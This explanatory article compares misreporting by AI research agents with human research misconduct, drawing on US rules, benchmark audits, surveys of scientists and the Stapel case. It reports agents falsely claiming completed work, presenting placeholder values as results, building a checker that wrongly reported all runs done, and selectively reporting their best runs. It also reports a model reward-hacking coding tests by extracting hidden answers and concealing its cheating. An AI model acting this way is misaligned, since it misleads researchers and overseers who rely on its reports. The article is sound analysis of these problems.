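# How misreporting by AI research agents differs from human research misconduct

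## What do research misconduct and misreporting by an AI agent mean?

AI research agents are systems that use a language model to plan and run experiments or analyses and write up the results, often as a complete scientific paper. Some of these papers describe experiments that the agent never ran, and some give numbers that the agent's own files contradict. Both are examples of misreporting, a general term for any report that departs from the actual work or its findings, whatever the cause or intent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond fabrication* that commentary on agents tends to use a stronger word, fabrication. That word comes from the rules on research misconduct, which lawmakers and universities wrote for people.

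Two invented cases show where a term borrowed from human research misconduct starts to fit an AI agent poorly. In the first, a materials scientist owes her funder a table of simulated hardness values for eight alloys. Three of her simulations have crashed and the report is due on Friday, so she types in three plausible numbers. In the second, an agent has the same job and the same three simulations crash. The agent had earlier put stand-in values in the table script to test the layout. Those values are never overwritten for the three missing alloys, and the finished paper presents all eight values as simulation results. If the scientist's three numbers happen to match the agent's, the two tables are identical, and a reader who relies on either is misled in the same way.

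### The US federal definition

*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), governs misconduct in biomedical research in the United States. The department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The rule took effect on January 1, 2025, and institutions must follow it for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. Other federal agencies use a government-wide policy from 2000 that lists the same three acts (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism).

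The acts that count as research misconduct are fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fabrication means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification means manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without due credit, which has little to do with reporting false results.

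A finding of misconduct requires, besides the act itself, a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community and proof that the allegation is more likely true than not. The person must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. HHS defines acting intentionally as aiming to carry out the act, knowingly as being aware of the act, and recklessly as being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. ORI proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary, so the term has no fixed meaning in the rule.

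The scientist's case is clear because she made up results, reported them, and knew what she was doing. The agent's table fits the description of the act of fabrication nearly as well, since no simulation produced the three values and the paper reports them as findings. Stand-in values are ordinary practice in software, and the University of Maine's *Research Misconduct* policy expressly excludes synthetic or test data from its definition of fabrication when they are used for testing. But that exclusion no longer applies once the paper presents the values as results.

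State of mind is much harder to judge, because aim, awareness and indifference are facts about a mind, and whether a language model can intend to deceive is disputed. An agent leaves a trace, a stored record of its steps, code, outputs and intermediate text, which may well contain a line such as "use dummy values for now". In a scientist's notebook, that line would be strong evidence that the scientist knew the values were made up, but in a trace it shows only that the model generated the line and later generated a paper that contradicts it. Honest error also fits poorly, because the term normally describes someone who believed something false.

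An AI agent also cannot be the respondent in a misconduct case, because HHS defines the respondent as an individual. An investigation that recommends a finding must likewise identify the individual or individuals responsible. Who should answer for an agent's report is a separate question. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that the agent cannot, because it is unable to bear moral responsibility.

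Even the acts that define research misconduct fit AI agents unevenly. Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a consultancy's account of ORI's advice, explains that fabrication concerns data or results. Invented references, perhaps the best-known fault of language models, may therefore not count as fabrication unless the references are themselves the data, as they can be in a literature review.

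It helps to keep "misconduct" separate from "fabrication" and "falsification." Misconduct is a finding about a person, while the other two terms can describe how a report departs from the record, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

### Questionable research practices and the replication crisis

Much bad reporting by scientists falls below the legal threshold for misconduct. Conduct that falls below it but still biases results is called a questionable research practice. Two examples are selective reporting and p-hacking, which can bias a paper's results even when every number in it is real. In selective reporting, a researcher leaves out the analyses that failed, or measures six outcomes and writes up only the two that worked. In p-hacking, she changes the exclusion rules and control variables until a result becomes statistically significant, then reports only that version.

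At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a test for an effect that does not exist has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed. Twenty independent tests of this kind have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one success. A reader who is shown that success but not told about the other nineteen tests cannot judge how likely it was to arise by chance.

These practices are hard to separate from falsification because the federal definition of falsification includes omitting results. They often don't count as misconduct, probably because misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and the more common a habit is in a field, the harder it is to call a departure. Agents also report results selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best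 result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

Questionable practices became a public concern through the replication crisis. Mostly since 2011, researchers have discovered that many published findings do not reappear when other researchers repeat the study. Scientists at the drug company Amgen reported in 2012 that they had confirmed 6 of 53 landmark papers in cancer research. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies, and the share reporting a significant result fell from 97 percent in the originals to 36 percent in the repeats. A later project repeated 21 social-science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science* and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them. People usually attribute the crisis to samples too small for a reliable estimate, journals that prefer positive results,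 selective reporting and p-hacking, unshared data and code, and careers that depend on publication. Fraud also contributed (the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers), but few accounts treat it as the main cause.

### How a research agent works, and where its report can part from the record

An AI agent produces a paper through a long series of automated steps, and at nearly every step the paper can stop matching the record of the work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in detail in *Into the Unknown*. For their benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, they had nine agents each attempt 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories.

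The agent begins with an earlier paper, the code and data behind it, and a task specification. The specification states the research direction, what must stay fixed, what the agent may decide, what would count as success and which files it must submit. One of its rules of conduct is that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents in this benchmark therefore started with the standard of honesty in their instructions.

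A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness, executes the commands and code the model writes and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model then writes again, and this can go on for a long time. The agent built on the model Kimi K3 recorded a median of 4,409 steps per paper. DeepSeek's agent ran for longer but recorded 261, because harnesses count steps very differently. Lee and colleagues set no time limit. Whenever an agent ended its session, they relaunched it to review its own workspace, for up to five rounds. The agent then submitted a paper, the code and the execution logs.

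Agents sometimes run fewer experiments than the task requires, or substitute an easier comparison, without permission. A human researcher may make the same changes for good reasons. They lead to misreporting only if the paper describes the original study instead of the one carried out. Misreporting can also occur when the code implements a different method from the one in the paper.

In one of the benchmark's cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (mathematical functions at the core of the method) at two settings, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments included those families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled, and the agent kept trusting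 it in later reviews. A statement that all planned runs had finished would have been false, even though nobody had invented anything.

The record may also be missing. Agents4Science, a Stanford-hosted conference for research by AI systems, published a Code Audit Report on one submission whose paper gave detection rates and accuracy scores. The submission contained no scripts for that evaluation and no raw outputs, so an auditor had nothing to check these figures against. A missing record does not prove fabrication, because an agent may have computed a value and never saved it. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept the label "not found" separate from fabrication when they hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers.

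When writing a paper, some agents insert computed values through macros, short commands that stand for a stored number. If the model types the number itself, no mechanism links the number to a run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two examples. One paper reports an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 bits, and an output file contains 0.87487 under a matching name. Another says that a model component "obtains" 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the entry that best fits the sentence is a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source. A misattributed number like this one exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. A scientist could make the same mistake by copying from the wrong row of a spreadsheet, and most colleagues would call it an honest error.

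Stand-in values like those in the opening case's table are a comparatively rare kind of failure. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 papers failed the integrity check, and the language model that graded them found hard-coded results, presented as if the agent had computed them, in only two. Claims to have finished work that was never done were far more common. The word "fabrication" suggests an agent making up figures, which is not what usually goes wrong, though some of the more common failures are just as false.

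### Unasked misreporting, fraud with a model, and the unaware operator

A language model can contribute to a false paper in different ways, and these call for different responses. In the opening case, the agent misreports without being asked to. Its operator, the person who set it to work, wanted an accurate table and would have preferred that the agent admit three simulations had crashed. *Into the Unknown* tests this situation, since its instructions require honest numbers.

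A person may also use a model to commit fraud. NIH (2026), in a reminder to its grant holders, says it may treat "generating data with AI and claiming it was obtained another way" as possible misconduct. The federal definition easily covers this case, because the person intends the fraud and uses the model as a tool. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a 2026 test in which Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg gave 13 models requests ranging from naive curiosity to open fraud. All the models gave at least some help once the user kept the conversation going, though Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. The results have not been peer reviewed, and a language model did the grading. A model that refuses every such request could still fill a table with placeholder values when nobody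 has asked it to cheat.

An operator may also publish an agent's false report without knowing that it is false. Morten Rosenmeier, who chairs a Danish committee for the protection of scientific work, told the University Post, a Copenhagen university newspaper, that a researcher who presents data invented by an AI system as genuine may end up committing data fabrication. As the newspaper explains the Danish rules, this counts as misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

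Applying the American rule depends on how recklessness is defined. When commenters on the draft asked ORI for examples that would separate careless supervision from reckless supervision, ORI tied the definition to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An operator who had no reason to expect false numbers from an agent could plausibly claim honest error. That claim gets weaker as evidence about agents spreads, because operators are more likely to know the risk. Yet *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that scientists may pay less attention to what AI systems do as the systems become better at research. An operator who has read the benchmark results and publishes an agent's table unchecked in late 2026 looks much closer to "indifference to a known risk" than one who published one unchecked a few years earlier, though an investigating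 committee would still have to decide how much that operator knew.

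## How often do AI agents and human scientists misreport?

Audits of papers written by AI agents have found misreporting rates from about 7 percent to 84 percent, depending on what the auditors counted. In surveys, between 0.2 and 8.3 percent of scientists admit to serious misconduct. These ranges can't be compared directly because the audits examine papers, while the surveys rely on scientists to report their own misconduct.

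### Audits of papers written by agents

The most detailed recent figures come from *Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues for which nine agents wrote 135 papers. Ten scientists proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own work, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set out what each follow-up had to achieve. Lee and colleagues turned these requirements into two rubrics, or lists of specific questions for a grader. One covers the science, and the other, the integrity rubric, covers faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever it reported. The agents' instructions stated every condition in both rubrics, so no agent failed because of a hidden rule.

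An LLM judge, a language model used to grade or audit another model's output, checked each paper against its code and logs. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. A paper passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

Of the 135 papers, 114 (84 percent) failed the integrity check. The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence. Some of these numbers were misattributed, an error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied. The judge found false claims of completed work in 68 papers. In 23, the agent had used held-out data, which is meant for the final test, while still developing its method. The judge also found 21 papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions, 15 with misreported results for the baseline (the existing method used for comparison),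 and 2 with hard-coded results presented as computed. These counts overlap because one paper can have several faults.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", but the rubric tests records and cannot show why a record is wrong. It also covers more than misreporting. Using held-out data too early is a fault of method, and becomes misreporting only if the paper presents the final test as clean. A claim can also fail the rubric because nobody can verify it, even if it is true. The 85 papers with contradicted numbers, 63 percent of the total, are a safer measure of how many contain false statements.

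The agents differed a great deal, as the results from Lee and colleagues show:

| Model running the agent | Papers passing every integrity question (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Share of integrity questions passed | Papers with a false claim of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% | 2 |
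| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% | 11 |

The count of 114 failures depends on strict grading, under which a paper fails if it fails a single question. This can make a fairly careful agent look bad. If a rubric had 20 questions and an agent passed each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 36 percent of its papers (0.95²⁰) would pass. Lee and colleagues therefore also report a looser grading that passes a paper if it meets at least 90 percent of the questions. Under it, 31 papers pass instead of 21, and the failure rate drops from 84 to 77 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 gains most, going from 4 passes to 9. The six weakest agents still pass nothing, because they fail at least a third of the questions, so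 the choice of grading mainly affects the results of the best three.

More awkwardly, the judge and the best-scoring agent both run on GPT-6 Astra. The model may be lenient towards papers like those it would write, or may miss the same mistakes when grading that it makes when writing. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts by giving the original scientists anonymised papers by three agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal. But the agents were Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison included none of Astra's papers. Lee and colleagues also asked the experts about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, which is different from asking them to check each number against the logs.

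Repeating the grading doesn't settle whether Astra is biased either, because a biased judge can be consistent. Astra's four gradings all reached the same integrity verdict on 86.5 percent of a sample of 52 papers, which made it more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, which Lee and colleagues tried as a second judge. Astra also failed four of its own papers and gave fairly good marks to Opus 5.5, a competitor's model, which is evidence against a large bias. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less secure, since each agent wrote only 15 papers. Four failures in 15 fit reasonably well with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8 to 55 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval).

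The published breakdown doesn't explain why Astra's four failing papers have only two entries between them in the seven fault categories. Evenly split gradings might account for the missing entries, because a tie counts as failing a question even though no majority of gradings found a fault.

Writers on research agents often cite an older and simpler figure, that about 80 percent of agents' results are fabricated or invalid. It comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 machine-learning research tasks taken from conference workshops. For the stage in which an agent runs experiments, Chen and colleagues used only ten of the tasks, to keep the work manageable. They gave these to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. With so small a sample, that result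 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

These were fabrications in the ordinary sense. The agent typically hit a runtime error or a missing software package, made up plausible results to fill the gap, and reported them, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate. An LLM judge produced the count of eight, but in a separate analysis Chen and colleagues had people check the suspected faults that two LLM judges had flagged in papers from two research systems. Each system's papers contained faked results for more than half of the ten tasks, and almost every paper from AI Scientist V2 contained them. The annotators worked from the judges' lists, so they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find faults that both judges had missed.

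Newer agents seem to invent results much less often. Placeholder results appeared in 8 of 10 tasks in 2025, while in the 2026 benchmark 2 of 135 papers had hard-coded results, both by agents running openly released models (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Later models from the same developer also did better within the 2026 benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 passed no papers and Opus 5.5 passed four.

Working conditions, as well as better models, may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues gave their agents the original code and data, powerful machines, unlimited time and several chances to review their work. The agent tested by Chen and colleagues had a server with four consumer graphics cards, and its false results often followed a crash. Running a current model on the same ten tasks and server would help separate the effect of the model from that of the conditions.

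A third audit gives a much lower figure, though much of the disagreement between audits comes from what each one counts. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system whose papers human reviewers checked against the code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 21 (7.4 percent) mentioned fabricated experimental results, and 16 of those recorded a formal integrity violation. The 7.4 percent is a share of reviews, which may differ from the share of papers. It also counts only fabricated results, because the reviewers recorded mismatches between paper and code, untraceable numbers and nonexistent references separately. The closest figure in *Into the Unknown* is therefore the 2 papers in 135 (about 1.5 percent) with hard-coded results, since the 84 percent covers a much broader category.

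### What scientists admit in surveys

Most estimates of how often human scientists misreport come from surveys of scientists. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys conducted between about 1986 and 2005. Seven of them asked scientists about their own conduct, with response rates of about 24 to 64 percent. On average, 1.97 percent of respondents (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45) admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Up to 33.7 percent admitted to other questionable research practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling.

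The answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. When Fanelli kept only the questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the average fell to 1.06 percent. Scientists were more willing to say they had modified results "to improve the outcome" than to say they had reported results they knew to be untrue, though some may have been describing the same act. Fourteen percent of respondents said they knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data. That figure could be higher than the share of scientists who do it, because several people can report the same case.

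Fanelli argues that 2 percent is probably an underestimate, because scientists have good reason to hide fraud and almost none to confess to fraud they didn't commit. A survey of biomedical trainees in San Diego supports this argument: 4.9 percent admitted to having modified results, but 81 percent said they would cherry-pick, omit or invent data if it got them a grant or a publication.

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity tried to make it safer for researchers to admit misconduct. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in every field at 22 Dutch universities and medical centres were invited, and 6,813 completed the survey. The response rate was 21 percent at the eight institutions that supported the project, and the team could not reliably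 calculate it for the others. Respondents answered yes or no on whether they had made up data or results in the previous three years, and on whether they had manipulated research materials, data or results in that time.

For these two questions the survey used randomised response, a technique that hides what any one answer means. In a simple version, which Fanelli describes, each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they mark "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. If a share p of people have committed the act, the share y who mark "yes" should be

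y = 1/2 + p/2, so p = 2y − 1.

If 52 percent mark "yes", about 4 percent have committed the act, but nobody can tell which ones. But any error in the percentage marking "yes" doubles when it is converted into the percentage who committed the act. The estimate also counts people who wrongly mark "yes" because they misunderstand the instructions as offenders.

From a Dutch survey, Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3 percent of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2 percent had falsified it, and 8.3 percent (confidence interval 6.2 to 10.3 percent) had done at least one. The 8.3 percent figure is about four times Fanelli's average, even though the Dutch survey asked about only three years, which may leave out most of a researcher's career.

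The Dutch survey asked respondents directly how often they engaged in 11 questionable practices, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). In total, 51.3 percent said they engaged in at least one often, meaning they gave it a score of 5 or more. By the same measure, the most common practices were not submitting valid negative studies for publication (17.5 percent) and saying too little about a study's flaws and limitations (17 percent). The 51.3 percent figure would have been higher with a lower cut-off and probably lower with a shorter list of practices.

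Estimates of misconduct can vary widely between surveys. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2018 survey that received 7,291 answers to 31,206 questionnaires (23 percent). Of those who answered, 0.2 to 0.3 percent reported fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch estimate is roughly 30 to 40 times higher, even though it leaves out plagiarism. Dutch and Norwegian scientists may differ, but a gap this large is probably due more to differences in how the questions were asked.

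Newer meta-analyses have not changed Fanelli's average much. According to *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, found that 2 to 3 percent of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and 10 to 13 percent to other questionable practices. Pooling more surveys makes an average more precise but can't correct for misconduct that respondents don't admit, so it is safest to treat these averages as minimums.

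### Why one rate cannot be divided by the other

Ratios of agent to human misreporting rates don't mean much, because the agent and human figures differ in at least three ways. The ratios also vary widely depending on which figures are used. Dividing the 84 percent of agent papers that failed by Fanelli's 2 percent suggests that agents misreport about 42 times as often as scientists. With Norway's 0.3 percent, the ratio is about 280. Comparing the 7.4 percent from *FARS* with the Dutch 8.3 percent suggests that agents misreport slightly less often than scientists.

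The most obvious difference is that surveys of scientists count only what people know they did and are willing to admit, while audits of agents count whatever an examiner finds, including mistakes the writer never noticed. A scientist who accidentally copied a number from the wrong row of a spreadsheet would truthfully deny falsifying anything, but an agent that made the same mistake would fail the integrity check.

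Fanelli lists several older figures for human scientists that come from inspection. The *Journal of Cell Biology* found improperly manipulated images in 8 of 800 submitted papers. Between 1977 and 1990, routine data audits by the US Food and Drug Administration found deficiencies and flaws in 10 to 20 percent of studies, and 2 percent of clinical investigators were judged guilty of serious misconduct. The 84 percent for agents measures faults rather than guilt, so it should be compared with the 10 to 20 percent, if with anything. Even that comparison is rough, because clinical investigators decades ago worked under different rules and left different records.

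Auditors also find more problems when they have more records to inspect. Agents in a benchmark leave code and logs for nearly everything they do. Scientists often don't, and in the Dutch survey 14.5 percent said they frequently kept inadequate research notes. When notes are missing, an auditor can criticise their absence but may never discover that a number was wrong.

The surveys also count people, while the audits count papers or reviews. The two can be linked with a simple formula if everyone publishes the same number of papers:

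share of false papers = share of people who misreport × share of those people's papers that are false.

The Dutch figure of 8.3 percent is a share of researchers, and it does not show what share of papers is false. With ten papers per researcher over the three years, 0.83 percent of papers would be false if each offender falsified one, and 8.3 percent if each falsified all ten. Fanelli notes that people caught committing misconduct have usually done it more than once, but they may not be typical of all offenders. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that researchers studying questionable practices often confuse the number of people who have ever used a practice with how common the practice is. Their survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries found widespread involvement in such practices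 but no systematic use.

Agents would look even worse if they were counted the way surveys count people, by the share who have ever misreported. All nine agents in *Into the Unknown* made a false claim of completed work in at least one paper, so that share would be 100 percent, compared with the 50 percent of papers that contain such a claim. The difference is larger for GPT-6 Astra, which would count as an offender because of one paper in 15.

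The studies also covered different kinds of work. Surveys cover everything a researcher did over several years, much of it routine, while Lee and colleagues chose problems that nobody had solved. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientist's conditions for success, and in 83 the agent missed the scientific targets. Reporting honestly would often have meant admitting failure, so these agents had many more occasions to misreport than they would have had in a routine analysis.

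Scientists who reach the same point can change the question, ask a colleague for help or drop the project. The agents had none of these options and had to hand in a paper every time. A dropped project never becomes a false paper, but unsubmitted negative studies still make the human literature look too positive. An audit of finished papers would miss that bias.

The human record could look worse under the agents' rubric, because a rule that every number must trace to a log entry would fail the many published papers that come without complete logs. That would not show that scientists misreport as often as agents do, since a paper can lack logs and still be correct. The 85 agent papers with contradicted numbers, by contrast, had evidence against those numbers in their own files. Existing surveys don't measure how many human papers have the same problem.

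### What a fair comparison would need

To compare misreporting rates directly, a study's organizers would give human researchers and agents the same problems, code, data and deadline. Both groups would keep full logs, and both could report that the work could not be done. Auditors would apply one rubric to all the papers without knowing whether a human or an agent had written each one. They would record whether a statement was false separately from any judgement about intent, because intent is the part of the definition of human research misconduct that fits agents worst.

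Lee and colleagues hid from their experts which agent had written each paper, but all of those papers came from agents. Chen and colleagues used human reviewers, also on agents' papers, so neither audit can show how often human scientists misreport.

A cheaper test would use human papers that already have public code and data. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit with four checks that could be adapted for this. The first reruns the submitted code and compares the score with the one in the paper, allowing for random variation. The second looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, the third looks up every reference in scholarly databases, and the fourth compares the paper's description of the method with what the code does. These checks could be applied to human papers too, although the first works only where there is a program to run and an agreed way of scoring it. They would suit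 computational research but be of little use for interviews or laboratory work. Researchers who share their code are probably also more careful than average, so the test might understate how often human scientists misreport.

Keeping the auditors blind would be difficult because agents and people write differently, and their files differ even more. An agent's folder may hold thousands of logged steps, while a scientist's holds a few scripts. The organisers could put everything into a common format, then ask the auditors to guess whether an agent or a person wrote each paper. If the guesses were much better than chance, the blinding would have failed. Any LLM judge should also be a model that isn't being tested, to avoid the problem of Astra grading itself.

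The test would need far more than 15 papers from each group. It would need about 200 papers by people and 200 by agents to have a good chance of telling a 10 percent misreporting rate from a 20 percent rate. Comparing individual models would take about 200 papers from each model.

The organisers would also have to find out how many errors the audit misses. They could plant known errors in some papers from both groups and count how many the auditors caught. Suppose the auditors caught 90 percent of the planted errors in agents' papers, which have full logs, but only 45 percent in human papers. If they found the same number of real errors in each group, the human papers would probably contain about twice as many real errors.

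## What drives each to misreport?

Explanations of human research fraud usually combine career pressure, a belief that the hypothesis is true anyway, the opportunity to cheat unnoticed, and an excuse that makes cheating feel acceptable. An AI agent has no career to protect, so explanations of its false reports focus mainly on how developers train it and what its instructions require.

### Human motives and the case of Diederik Stapel

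Motives are hard to study because most people who could describe them are hiding what they did. Most San Diego trainees said they would distort or invent data to get a grant or a publication, which suggests that career pressure is a motive, but they were answering a hypothetical question. Confessions are more detailed, but people who confess may shape their accounts to make themselves look better.

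The fraud of the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel is unusually well documented. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, from the three universities where he had worked, examined all 137 of his publications, according to Levelt, one of the chairs. Their joint final report is *Flawed science* (2012). The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) summarises the findings: certain fraud in 55 publications, signs of fraud in 11 older ones, and tainted data in ten doctoral theses that Stapel supervised.

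Stapel's memoir describes the first time he faked data, in a passage quoted by the blogger Neuroskeptic in *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*. He had already been using questionable practices to improve his data, but these had stopped producing the results he wanted. Alone in his office at Groningen, he changed an unexpected 2 to a 4 and a 3 to a 5. He undid the changes, looked at the closed door, made them again and ran the statistics.

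One reason he gives is ambition. He wanted to publish in the best journals and speak in the largest room at conferences. He also believed in the result. The literature supported it, two earlier experiments had worked, and researchers elsewhere were getting good results, so he felt "entitled to adjust the results just a little". Scientific American's *The quest for underlying order* quotes a similar explanation from his 2013 interview with the *New York Times Magazine*. After an experiment failed, he created the data set instead of repeating or dropping the experiment, because he had already spent a lot of time on it and was convinced his hypothesis was valid. A scientist this sure of the answer can see inventing data as a shortcut to a true conclusion.

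Stapel's position gave him the opportunity. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011) describes his usual method, based on Tilburg University's interim report. He would design a study with a student or colleague, claim to run it himself, and hand over a processed data file that was often entirely fictitious. Collaborators regarded this as a favour, and colleagues who remarked that his data were "too good to be true" meant it as a compliment. When one student kept asking for the raw data, Stapel accused the student of questioning his abilities as a renowned professor.

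The best evidence on excuses comes from the researchers around Stapel. *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2013), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, quotes the final report, in which interviewees explained breaches of scientific method by saying that they had learned these habits in practice and that everyone they knew did the same. The committees criticised this culture but held Stapel solely responsible for the fraud. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, objects that the committees judged with hindsight, because they knew the papers were fraudulent and the journals' reviewers did not. This objection weakens the criticism of the field more than it weakens the account of Stapel's own motives.

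Stapel's explanations also changed over time. DutchNews' *Stapel's reign of error* (2011) reports a 2011 statement in which he denied acting out of self-interest and blamed the pressure to score and publish. By 2013 he no longer denied that ambition had driven him, but said he had also been on a quest for beauty. These changes make it hard to say how much each motive contributed, and a single case can't show how common any of them is. What he knew is much clearer than why he did it. If the memoir is accurate, he knew the true value of each number as he replaced it, and he hesitated because he knew the change was wrong.

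### How training could lead an agent to misreport

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it using ratings or scores of its output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages encourage plausible falsehoods.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Suppose a test contains equal shares of valid statements and random errors, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

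generation error rate ≥ 2 × recognition error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text. Both are often small, so the model will produce many false statements about any subject where it cannot distinguish true from false. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

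A model can't work out the result of a crashed simulation from what it has learned, just as it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent must invent a result. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would make no errors if it always answered "I don't know". An agent can also open its files and find that the result is missing.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing never scores worse. If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score from guessing would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and abstaining would be better whenever p was below one half. *On the Fundamental Limits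 of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Applying this argument to research agents is an inference, though a natural one. If an agent fails when it submits no paper but might pass with an invented table, inventing the table gives it a better expected score.

Human ratings may have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. A rater who sees a finished report but not its logs can't tell a measured number from an invented one, and will probably prefer a complete table to one with gaps. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, cite research suggesting that this training favours carrying on over refusing. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions,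 which raters can check. Raters can rarely check whether an experiment took place.

Training can also encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing the intended task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that reward hacking had made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure (METR, 2026). METR uses a "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this horizon from more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure.

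By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

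A model could cheat on a test without misreporting, by exploiting a loophole and then describing accurately what it had done. But METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness, yet it ranked in the top three of the nine agents in *Into the Unknown* for research integrity. The tasks were very different, and METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. Still, a model's cheating on scored coding tests seems to be a poor guide to how honestly it writes papers.

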